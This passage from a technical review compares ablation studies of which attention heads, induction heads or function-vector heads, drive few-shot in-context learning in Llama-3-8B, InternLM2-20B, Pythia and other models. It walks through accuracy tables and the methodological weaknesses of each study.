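| InternLM2-20B | SUBJ | 64.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 | 52.3 | 63.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | SST-2 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 94.1 |

The change is most striking on SST-2 in Llama-3-8B. The intact model did about equally well with either set of labels, at 94.6% and 94.0%. Removing the same ten top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on the same reviews by 2.1 points with Positive and Negative but by 23.3 with Foo and Bar, where random removal lowered it by 1.0. The gap between ranked and random removal rose from 2.1 to 22.3 points. On ETHOS, the gap with 1% of heads removed went from −2.1 to 10.9 points.

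BoolQ in InternLM2-20B gives the clearest comparison. With Yes and No as labels, examples don't improve the model's accuracy, which is 88.6% with none, 88.5% with five and 88.3% with ten. Removing 3% of heads by rank and substituting zeros lowered ten-shot accuracy by 0.4 points with these labels and by 15.8 points with Foo and Bar. Substituting means instead lowered the Foo and Bar score from 80.7% to 63.6%, close to what the model would get by always giving the more common answer, while random removal lowered it to 78.8%. Without its top-ranked heads, the model can evidently still work out the answer from a passage, but it has trouble giving that answer in labels whose meaning it must take from the prompt.

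Crosbie and Shutova note that removing 3% of heads from Llama-3-8B did no more harm than removing 1%, and infer that the responsible heads are among those with the highest scores. That inference is sound only for SST-2. On SUBJ and ETHOS, removing 1% had already lowered accuracy to about 50%, so it could not fall much further.

Tests with unrelated labels do not always show a dependence on the top-ranked heads. InternLM2-20B lost less than 2 points on SST-2 with 69 of these heads removed, although it must have learned somehow which label goes with which class. On WiC, its accuracy fell 3.0 points from 57.2% when the top-ranked 1% of heads were removed.

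### Knowing the labels and choosing between them

Examples can show a model which words are permitted answers and which of those words fits the question. The scoring method determines how much an accuracy figure reflects each kind of information. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the permitted words, so the model does not need examples to learn which words are permitted.

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Their prompts contained no instructions, just a sentence followed by a cue such as "Type:". With eight examples, Llama-2-70B's accuracy was 80.6%. It fell to 2.5%, far below what guessing between the labels would achieve, when the outputs of the top 10% of induction heads were replaced with zeros. Removing the same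 number of random heads only lowered it to 79.1%.

Without examples, the intact model also scored about 80 points lower than with eight. But a simple classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on the residual stream at the last token separated the classes almost as well in zero-shot prompts as in few-shot ones. Most of the information needed for the task was present without examples, but the model did not output the expected words. A drop to 2.5% therefore does not mean that the model has lost the information that distinguishes positive from negative reviews, and it is not comparable with a drop to 50% under multiple-choice scoring.

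Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored heads separately for the two kinds of information. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $u_y$ the vector that the final matrix uses to score label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors. For two labels, with $y^{*}$ the right one and $y'$ the wrong one, the scores are:

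$$\mathrm{TR}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{TL}=\frac{a^{\top}(u_{y^{*}}-u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

A head's task-recognition (TR) score is high if much of its output concerns the labels, whether right or wrong. Its task-learning (TL) score is high if the output favours the right label over the wrong one. A head that raises the labels Foo and Bar equally can have a high TR score, but its TL score is zero.

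In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at around the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the top 50% for task learning. The paper concludes that induction heads mainly help a model recognise the set of labels. This cannot fully explain the SST-2 result, where removing ten heads lowered accuracy with Foo and Bar by 23 points under multiple-choice scoring. Raising both labels' scores equally changes no answers under that scoring, so those heads, or later components that rely on them, must affect the choice between the two labels. The findings are compatible, because the average rank of about 100 heads can be middling even if a few of them strongly favour the right label.

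### Whether the same heads matter at each shot count

Crosbie and Shutova removed the same set of heads, ranked on random tokens, at every shot count. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads of OPT-66B by gradient score separately for zero, one and five examples. The rankings agreed only moderately, with average correlations of about 0.4. The one-shot and five-shot rankings resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the zero-shot ranking, but the difference is about as large as the standard deviation across tasks, roughly 0.03. Bansal and colleagues do not report how well rankings agree when the shot count is the same but the questions differ, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

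To check whether the important heads behave like induction heads, they also removed the least important heads first and tracked how much of the model's total prefix-matching score remained. The heads important with examples generally had higher prefix-matching scores than those important without examples, which fits the BoolQ result in Llama-3-8B.

Examples also seem to make different tasks rely on more similar heads. Bansal and colleagues used the ranking from ReCoRD to decide which heads to remove for two common-sense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. With no examples, accuracy dropped sharply once more than half the heads were removed. The drop was milder with one example, and with five the disadvantage of using another task's ranking faded away.

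Even with a correlation of about 0.4 over 4,608 heads, the top-ranked heads can differ greatly. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the top heads for conveying a task through examples with the top heads for conveying it through a written instruction alone. Only a few heads in each model were on both lists.

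## Which kind of head few-shot accuracy depends on

Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching, which picks out induction heads, and concluded that these heads are essential for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt argue instead that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector (FV) heads, and that removing induction heads lowers accuracy largely because some of them also act as FV heads.

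### An older measure of in-context learning

The case for induction heads began with a different measurement. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that they carry out most in-context learning in large models. It measured in-context learning on ordinary text by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token with its loss on the 500th, because a model that uses its context well should predict later tokens better. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the token-loss difference:

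$$\mathrm{TLD}=L_{50}-L_{500}$$

The 2022 paper followed 34 models through training. Most of the improvement in its measure of in-context learning came in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. Removing those heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational. The paper also noted that in-context learning can be defined differently, as few-shot learning of specific tasks.

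Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. Removing FV heads, however, reduced few-shot accuracy more.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same two orders in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Their measurements of the loss at every position in a text help explain the reversal. When they removed 9% of heads by FV score, the loss rose near the start of the text and the increase then levelled off. When they removed 9% by prefix matching, the increase kept growing as the text went on.

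The token-loss difference is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, so equal increases in the two losses cancel. Suppose that removing FV heads raises both losses by 0.3. The difference stays the same, even though the model predicts worse. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 at token 50 and by 0.25 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.15, even though both losses rise less than when FV heads are removed. Something like this happened in Kapl and colleagues' conventionally trained model, where FV heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting later tokens.

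Copying can also improve a model's token-loss difference. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model in a way that discouraged copying. They left the second token of an adjacent pair out of the loss whenever that pair had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. The model's token-loss difference got worse during training, while that of an ordinary model suddenly improved. Yet the two models had similar average accuracies, 19.5% and 20.6%, on 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer instead of extracting it from the question. The ordinary model's lead on token-loss difference also disappeared when Şahin and colleagues used only tokens that copying could not predict.

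The 2022 evidence therefore says little about few-shot accuracy, which has to be tested directly.

### Sparing the heads that score high on both

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in twelve models and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. At first they removed the top heads on each ranking. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. The gap between FV and induction heads narrowed as they removed more heads.

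The growing overlap between the two sets of removed heads could explain that convergence. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with an exclusion rule. To remove 5% of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B, or about 51 heads, it works as follows:

1. Rank all the heads by prefix matching, and separately by FV score.
2. Protect the top 2% by FV score, which is about 20 heads.
3. Go down the prefix-matching ranking, skipping the protected heads, until 51 heads have been selected. Replace their outputs with averages and measure accuracy.
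4. Do the same in reverse, going down the FV ranking and protecting the top 2% by prefix matching.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads under this rule lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt report the results as curves, which range from roughly 20% to 50% accuracy for Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that a model can still learn from examples reasonably well without its induction heads if it keeps its top FV heads.

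The average over 1,900 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point, so a real difference of two or three points between removing induction heads and removing random heads could easily go unnoticed.

The random comparison may also make induction heads look less important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt say only that the random heads were randomly sampled, and don't mention excluding FV heads. When they remove 20% of the heads in Pythia-6.9B, a random set includes about four of the top 20 FV heads on average, while the induction set includes none. If those four heads matter as much as the rest of the experiment suggests, they account for some of the accuracy lost in random removal. Removing a random set that excluded the top FV heads would probably lower accuracy less, and removing the induction heads might then lower it more by comparison. At 5% the problem is smaller, because a random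 set includes about one top FV head.

The scoring methods may also favor FV heads. The FV score comes from ten-shot prompts like those in the test, while the prefix-matching score comes from random tokens. The scoring tasks are separate from the test tasks, so the ranking is not fitted to the test tasks, but the FV score is still much closer to what the test measures. This similarity may explain some of the difference between the rankings, rather than a difference between the two kinds of head.

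In the abstract of their February preprint, Yin and Steinhardt wrote that the FV mechanism "ultimately drives" in-context learning. They dropped that phrase from the abstract published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, but kept their main claims and still attributed few-shot learning primarily to FV heads.

### From open-ended answers to two labels

Yin and Steinhardt present their result as a challenge to Crosbie and Shutova, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

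| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | Twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Heads removed | 1% and 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Tasks | Classification benchmarks, letter and word patterns | Mostly short open-ended tasks, such as translating a word |
| Right answer | One of the labels in the examples | Often a word that no example contains |
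| Random heads | From the same layers, in the main experiment | From the whole model |
| Top FV heads spared | No | Tested with and without |

The most important difference is probably whether the examples contain the right answer. Copying from the prompt can help a model label a review "Positive" when several example reviews have that label, but it cannot directly supply the French word for "bread" if no example contains it.

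Şahin and colleagues tested this by leaving out every example that had the same answer as the question. The table shows five-shot accuracy for their ordinary model and for one whose training did little to encourage copying. AG News is a set of news articles that the models sort by topic.

| Task | Ordinary, usual examples | Ordinary, right answer left out | Little copying, usual examples | Little copying, right answer left out |
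|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 36.8 |
| AG News | 32.7 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 63.9 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

The ordinary model could hardly classify reviews or articles unless the right label was in the examples. Leaving the right answer out of the examples barely changed its accuracy on capitals and plurals, because the answer is almost never there anyway. This pattern is consistent with a model that relies on copying to classify reviews and articles but not to answer questions about capitals and plurals.

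The sentiment result probably overstates the role of copying. With only two labels, leaving out the right one means all five examples have the wrong one, so they mislead the model as well as failing to help it. The second model's low score with the usual examples is also hard to interpret. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, so the model may have learned to avoid repeating labels.

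Overlap with FV heads is also a weak explanation for the effect of Crosbie and Shutova's smallest removals. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of heads by prefix matching include none of the top 2% by FV score, so the exclusion rule doesn't change which heads are removed at 1% or 2%. If Llama-3-8B is similar, the ten heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed include few or none of the top FV heads. Yet removing them sharply lowered accuracy on SUBJ, and on SST-2 with the labels Foo and Bar. Computing FV scores for Llama-3-8B would show whether any of the ten are FV heads.

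The exclusion rule spares heads that score high on both measures, whichever kind is being removed, so it also leaves open whether these heads matter because they match earlier tokens, because they carry information about the task, or both. Crosbie and Shutova's knockout test bears on this question, and its result cannot be explained by the sparing of FV heads. On the letter and word tasks, blocking only the links that induction would use caused most of the drop in accuracy that removing the heads caused.

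But the knockout does not show that few-shot accuracy depends on induction either, because it would also cut off any FV head among the ranked heads from the labels. Applying the knockout only to induction heads with low FV scores would help separate the explanations.

The evidence is consistent with few-shot accuracy depending on different kinds of head for different tasks. FV heads matter most when the examples show what to do and the model must produce a new word. Heads with high prefix-matching scores matter more when the model must choose between labels whose meaning it can learn only from the prompt. Testing the exclusion rule on the classification benchmarks, with a layer-matched control, would show whether this is right.

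### FV heads that began as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually, as the FV scores did.

Many heads that ended up with high FV scores had high prefix-matching scores early in training, and these fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction, since those that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

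Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that the model learns early and later replaces with a better one. The conjecture would explain the order of events, the one-way change and the small effect of removing induction heads from a fully trained model, but not why some FV heads never had high prefix-matching scores.

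The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then fall because their attention is split between mechanisms, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely. If the combination were important, FV heads with low prefix-matching scores should matter less, but removing them still does a lot of harm.

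Observing heads during training cannot show whether FV heads need induction heads to form. Şahin and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it changes the training itself. In their ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, but only one did in the model trained so that copying helped little. FV heads still formed in that model and still mattered for its few-shot accuracy. When the examples did not include the right answer, both models began to learn the tasks at about the same point in training.

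Şahin and colleagues also checked whether the model copied less only because fewer tokens counted towards its loss. They trained another model for 5,000 steps, leaving the same number of tokens out of the loss but choosing them at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model whose loss left out the repeated pairs.

These results are evidence against the idea that FV heads can form only after strong induction heads suddenly appear. A weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture is still possible, because the training reduced prefix matching but did not eliminate it. The main results come from a single training run for each model, although Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in extra runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

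Another of their experiments suggests why the same heads might score high on both measures at different times. They took a model with random weights and inserted the output of one layer from a partly trained model, which added information about the previous token at each position. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match earlier tokens. If that tendency also makes a head more likely to become an FV head, the same head could take on both roles without one leading to the other.

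### Denoising heads

In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from the proposal that examples help a model discard information it doesn't need, rather than from copying or a function vector. Given a person's name and the word "label", for instance, a model could answer with the person's job or sex, and examples show which one is wanted.

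To find the relevant information, they trained a filter that keeps only a few directions in the residual stream. In one test on SST-2, a filter that kept at most two directions greatly improved accuracy on prompts without examples. They then removed each head in turn and measured what share of the variation between prompts still lay in the filter's directions. They called a head a denoising head if removing it lowered that share by more than a set threshold. These heads attend mostly to the question and are rarely the ones that attend strongly to the labels in the examples.

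Cho and colleagues compared zeroing denoising heads with zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. The table shows eight-shot accuracy averaged over six classification datasets. An answer counted as correct only if it was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary.

| Model | Right label in the examples | Intact | Denoising heads removed | Random heads removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
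| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 | 15.2 |

The gap was more than twice as large when the right label was absent from the examples, even though the models started with much lower accuracy. Llama-3-8B lost about two thirds of its accuracy in that case, compared with 7% when the label was present. This is what one would expect if induction heads can supply a label that appears in the examples but other heads have to supply it when it does not.

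Cho and colleagues also estimated the probability that removing a random set of heads would lower accuracy as much as removing the denoising heads. When the right label was absent, the probability was 0.2% for Llama-3-8B and 2% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. When the right label was present, it was 25% for the Qwen model, so that gap of 0.5 points could easily be chance.

Cho and colleagues searched only 7 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, so the full effect may be larger. But most denoising heads were specific to one dataset, so these figures do not show that a single set of heads supports classification in general. Discarding information also does not help when every input has its own answer, as with countries and their capitals. On such tasks, no filter they tried improved on the model without examples.

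### Context-matching heads

Some heads matter because induction heads depend on them. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from blocks of the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third. An induction head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" cannot select the right one to copy.

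A head counts as a context-matching head here if a simple classifier can tell from its output, with more than 85% accuracy, whether the current block is the same as the previous one. Replacing the outputs of these heads with zeros sharply reduced the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm, and almost none in the smallest model.

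Saanum and colleagues drew a new random set of heads for each of 32 sequences, which makes their average more reliable than one based on three draws. However, they excluded every head with a classifier accuracy above 55% from these sets, so they compared context-matching heads with the model's least informative heads instead of typical ones. They do not mention matching the layers.

Removing a single context-matching head from Qwen2.5-1.5B impaired an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones in the right kind of block. In a ranked removal, the resulting loss of accuracy would count toward the context-matching head's importance, even though the induction head does the copying.

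In this task, removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' predictions to chance level, while removing random heads had little effect. That is unsurprising for sequences made entirely of repeated random tokens, and it is weak evidence about which heads matter for film reviews or reading comprehension.

### Other heads and overlapping labels

FV heads and induction heads do not cover every case in which a few heads matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested a model on sums in which every answer is one too high, so that 1 + 1 = 3. With 16 examples, the model was right 86% of the time. After the removal of six heads, none of them FV heads, it went back to ordinary addition and scored 0% on the altered sums but 100% on standard ones.

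Some heads that respond to the examples make the answers worse. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found such heads, called "cancellers", in three Pythia models, and removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The FV score should rank these heads low, but the gradient score ignores the direction of an effect and could rank them near the top. Removing the top-ranked heads would then lower accuracy less.

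The labels can also overlap. Symbolic induction heads apply induction to abstract patterns instead of particular words, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between them and FV heads. The paper also tested Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, without examples. Adding a function vector to supply the task raised its accuracy on the pattern A B A from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same size lowered it to 0.5%.

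With the function vector in place, removing seven symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy from 86% to 65%. Removing nine retrieval heads, which turn the abstract pattern into an actual word, lowered it to 13%. On the pattern A B B, removing the symbolic induction heads had no effect, but removing the retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 89% to 29%. The model already had the task information in these tests, so it needed the retrieval heads to use that information, not to learn it from examples.

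## Differences between model families, sizes and training methods

Most of the detailed figures on ranked and random removal come from Llama-3-8B. Other models differ in how much accuracy they lose and in which kind of head matters most. The causes are hard to separate because released models usually differ from each other in more than one way.

### InternLM2-20B under the same protocol

Crosbie and Shutova repeated their experiment on InternLM2-20B with the same prompts and scoring. They chose this model because it is very good at finding a single fact in a long text, a skill that resembles an induction head's search for an earlier match. The table shows its accuracy after mean ablation. The random heads are layer-matched, and each prompt contains ten examples (20 for the four-label tasks). The last column gives Llama-3-8B's gap for comparison.

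| Task | Intact | 1% ranked | 1% random | Gap at 1% | 3% ranked | 3% random | Gap at 3% | Llama-3-8B, gap at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 13.5 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 11.6 | 26.2 |
| Recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 16.8 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 14.2 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 10.5 | 21.6 |
| Word pairs 1 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 4.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
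| Word pairs 2 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 0.9 | 94.1 | 98.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 8.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 31.8 | 21.3 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 80.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 1.1 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| SUBJ | 81.4 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 7.7 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| RTE | 87.2 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| ETHOS | 82.6 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 0.5 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

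Removing 1% of heads by rank lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy by 14.7 points on Repetition, 7.9 on SUBJ and 3.6 on RTE. Llama-3-8B lost about twice as much on each. Removing 1% at random also affected InternLM2-20B less, lowering its accuracy by at most 1.4 points on these tasks, compared with up to 5.8 for Llama-3-8B. The gap between ranked and random removal on Recursion is therefore similar in the two models, even though InternLM2-20B lost 5.4 points less to ranked removal.

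By Sida Wang's rule, the margin on RTE is about 4 points, so both RTE gaps and the difference between the two models on that benchmark could be noise. The SUBJ gaps would exceed their margins if the test set had about 115 sentences or more. On Repetition, the difference between the models is far too large to come from the choice of test sequences.

Starting accuracy does not explain why InternLM2-20B lost less than Llama-3-8B. InternLM2-20B started with lower accuracy on Repetition and higher accuracy on SUBJ, but it lost a smaller share of its advantage over guessing on both tasks. When 1% of heads were removed by rank, it lost 39% of that advantage on Repetition and 25% on SUBJ, while Llama-3-8B lost 77% and 57%.

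On the two four-label word tasks, removing 23 heads from InternLM2-20B lowered accuracy by only 9.4 and 2.1 points, but removing 69 lowered it by 36.0 and 25.6. On the first task, the larger removal eliminated 69% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 70% for Llama-3-8B. InternLM2-20B seems to depend on induction-like heads about as much as Llama-3-8B does on that task, but most of the damage appears only when heads further down the ranking are also removed.

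Crosbie and Shutova tested InternLM2-20B on BoolQ and SST-2 with ordinary labels only in their earlier experiment, which replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. On BoolQ, removing 3% of heads by rank lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 points when heads were removed at random. The same procedure lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 8.9 points by rank and 2.3 at random. If Llama-3-8B needs its top-ranked heads to keep ten passages apart, InternLM2-20B may have other ways of doing so, which would fit its skill with long texts. On SST-2, InternLM2-20B lost 1.0 point by rank and 0.1 at random.

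Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B differ in more than family. InternLM2-20B has two and a half times as many parameters, 48 layers instead of 32, and more than twice as many heads, so removing the same percentage of heads removes more than twice as many. Different developers trained the models on different data. The top 1% of heads may also include a larger share of the induction heads in one model than in the other. Running the protocol on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B would hold more of these factors constant.

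### Larger models in the same family

Yin and Steinhardt come closer to isolating the effect of size, because eleven of their twelve models belong to two families. Seven are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and four are GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion. The twelfth is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

In Pythia-70M, removing function-vector (FV) heads and removing induction heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. In larger models, removing FV heads did more harm than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found this widening both when they removed the top heads on each ranking and when they spared the heads that scored high on both. Token-loss difference depends more on induction heads than on FV heads, but this imbalance shrinks as models grow, which is consistent with the accuracy results.

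Larger models have more accuracy to lose, which could explain part of the trend in few-shot accuracy. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the intact model's accuracy above chance would help separate this effect from a real change in which heads matter. In Pythia-70M, the comparison at low percentages also depends on what one or two heads happen to do.

Nor does the Pythia family vary only in size. The table lists the number of heads in each model and their width.

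| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Head width | Yin and Steinhardt's observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 48 | 64 | Very low FV scores |
| 160M | 12 | 144 | 64 | |
| 410M | 24 | 384 | 64 | |
| 1B | 16 | 128 | 256 | High FV scores |
| 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 128 | High FV scores |
| 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | Function vector restores little accuracy |
| 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | |

Removing 5% of heads is a quite different intervention in the 410M and 1B models. It removes about 19 heads from the 410M model but only 6 from the 1B model, whose heads are four times as wide.

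FV scores do not rise steadily with model size, so they do not explain the trend in the removal results. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads are stronger in models whose heads are wide relative to the model's size. As a further test, they built function vectors from the top 2% of FV heads and added them a third of the way through each model, on prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia-2.8B, whose heads are narrower than those of the 1.4B and 6.9B models.

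There is little evidence for this idea. The vector worked in Pythia-6.9B, which has narrower heads relative to its parameter count than Pythia-2.8B, and in the largest GPT-2 model, which has a head width of only 64. The high scores in Pythia-1B could also reflect its small number of heads. If a similar total effect is split among 128 heads instead of 1,024, each head's share is larger.

Llama 2 also has very low FV scores, which Yin and Steinhardt tentatively attribute to its architecture. Yet removing its FV heads did more harm than removing its induction heads, and adding the function vector worked, so a low score does not mean that the model doesn't need the heads. A model that often answers correctly despite the scrambled prompts would also have low scores. Ranked removal depends only on the order of the scores within a model.

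### Models that grow or repeat their layers

Released models differ in too many ways to show what a training method does. Kapl and colleagues trained their own models for this purpose, including three based on the same 36-layer design. All three saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- The ordinary model had all 36 layers from the start.
- The depth-grown model started with four layers. At intervals, the training program duplicated the middle four, and the copies then trained independently. This saved an estimated 26% of the training computation.
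- The looped model has 28 distinct layers and runs eight of them twice, which makes 36 steps in total.

The ordinary and depth-grown models end up with the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training method unusually well. Each model has 16 heads per layer, or 576 in total, counting a head in a repeated layer once for each pass. Kapl and colleagues removed between 1% and 20% of them, about 5 to 115 heads, using Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule. They measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

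Removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the depth-grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. The training method thus changed how much the models depended on induction heads, although FV heads still mattered more in all three.

The depth-grown model had a higher F1 than the ordinary one before any removal, so its score could fall further. That cannot explain the looped model's result, because its F1 before removal was close to the ordinary model's. A model's dependence on its top heads also does not simply follow their prefix-matching scores. At the end of training, the depth-grown model's top heads scored higher than the ordinary model's, while the looped model's scored about the same as the ordinary model's.

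Duplicating a layer also duplicates its heads. In the depth-grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores descend from two heads that already scored high when the model had four layers. If the copies still do similar work, a leave-one-out score could miss their importance. Removing heads by rank can reveal it, because the copies are close together near the top of the ranking and many are removed at once.

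The removal method may favour FV heads. In the few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. The head still worked normally on earlier tokens, where an induction head might, for instance, connect one example with another. The FV score measures a head's effect at the last token, where the removal takes place. Replacing outputs throughout the prompt could therefore make induction heads look more important.

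Kapl and colleagues also trained each model only once. Two ordinary models with different random starting weights might also differ in how much they depend on induction heads, and a second run of each would show how large that difference is.

### Adding copied text to the training data

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests whether a model depends more on induction heads if its training data encourages them to form. At each of three sizes (0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters), one model trained on natural text alone, while others also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. In some versions the second half was reversed, and in others its direction was chosen by coin flip. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

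The experiment removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score. Because each layer has only 12 to 24 heads, this meant removing one head per layer, or between 4% and 8% of all heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on 19 simple ten-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word. A fall from 40% to 36% correct would appear as −10%.

| Training text | 0.13B, ranked | 0.13B, random | 0.5B, ranked | 0.5B, random | 1B, ranked | 1B, random |
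|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% | −14.6% | −4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −4.9% | +7.3% | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% | +5.3% | −8.3% | −1.2% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% | 0.0% | −12.5% | 0.0% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

At every size, removing heads by rank most harmed the model trained on natural text alone. The paper concludes that the snippets made induction-like activity more common but also more redundant, so each head mattered less.

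Subtracting the effect of random removal weakens this conclusion. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between the two removals was 14.1 percentage points for the model trained with forward copies, 12.5 for the one with both kinds and 10.4 for the one trained on natural text alone. The natural-text model has the largest difference only at the other two sizes. At the smallest size, much of that difference comes from a 17% improvement after random removal, which suggests these scores are noisy.

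The 1-billion-parameter models also do not test the question as intended. According to the paper's abstract, the snippets reliably increased induction-head activity, but at this size the natural-text model had the higher early peaks. Of the 30 heads selected for having the highest score in their layer, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and 6 in the model trained with forward copies. So the model with more induction-like heads was the one that lost more when they were removed, as one would expect if encouraging such heads increased dependence on them.

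The snippets also replaced some of the natural text, and the models trained with them were worse at predicting natural text. At the smallest size, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 25.8 or 26.2, compared with 21.8 for training on natural text alone. At 1 billion parameters, it was 14.9 compared with 14.1. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from training on less natural text rather than on more copies.

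The results for the two smaller sizes are some evidence that a model can have more induction-like heads without depending on them more. Şahin and colleagues' model, whose training discouraged copying, is stronger evidence that training can change which heads form.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example to follow instructions or write out its reasoning. This post-training could make more heads important, or change how the model uses the ones that already were.

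Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, studied "select-and-copy" heads, which pick out an option in a multiple-choice question. For each option, they compared a head's query at the last token with its key at the line break after that option, and counted the best match as the head's choice. When they zeroed the outputs of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B that chose correctly more often than chance, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads in five separate draws.

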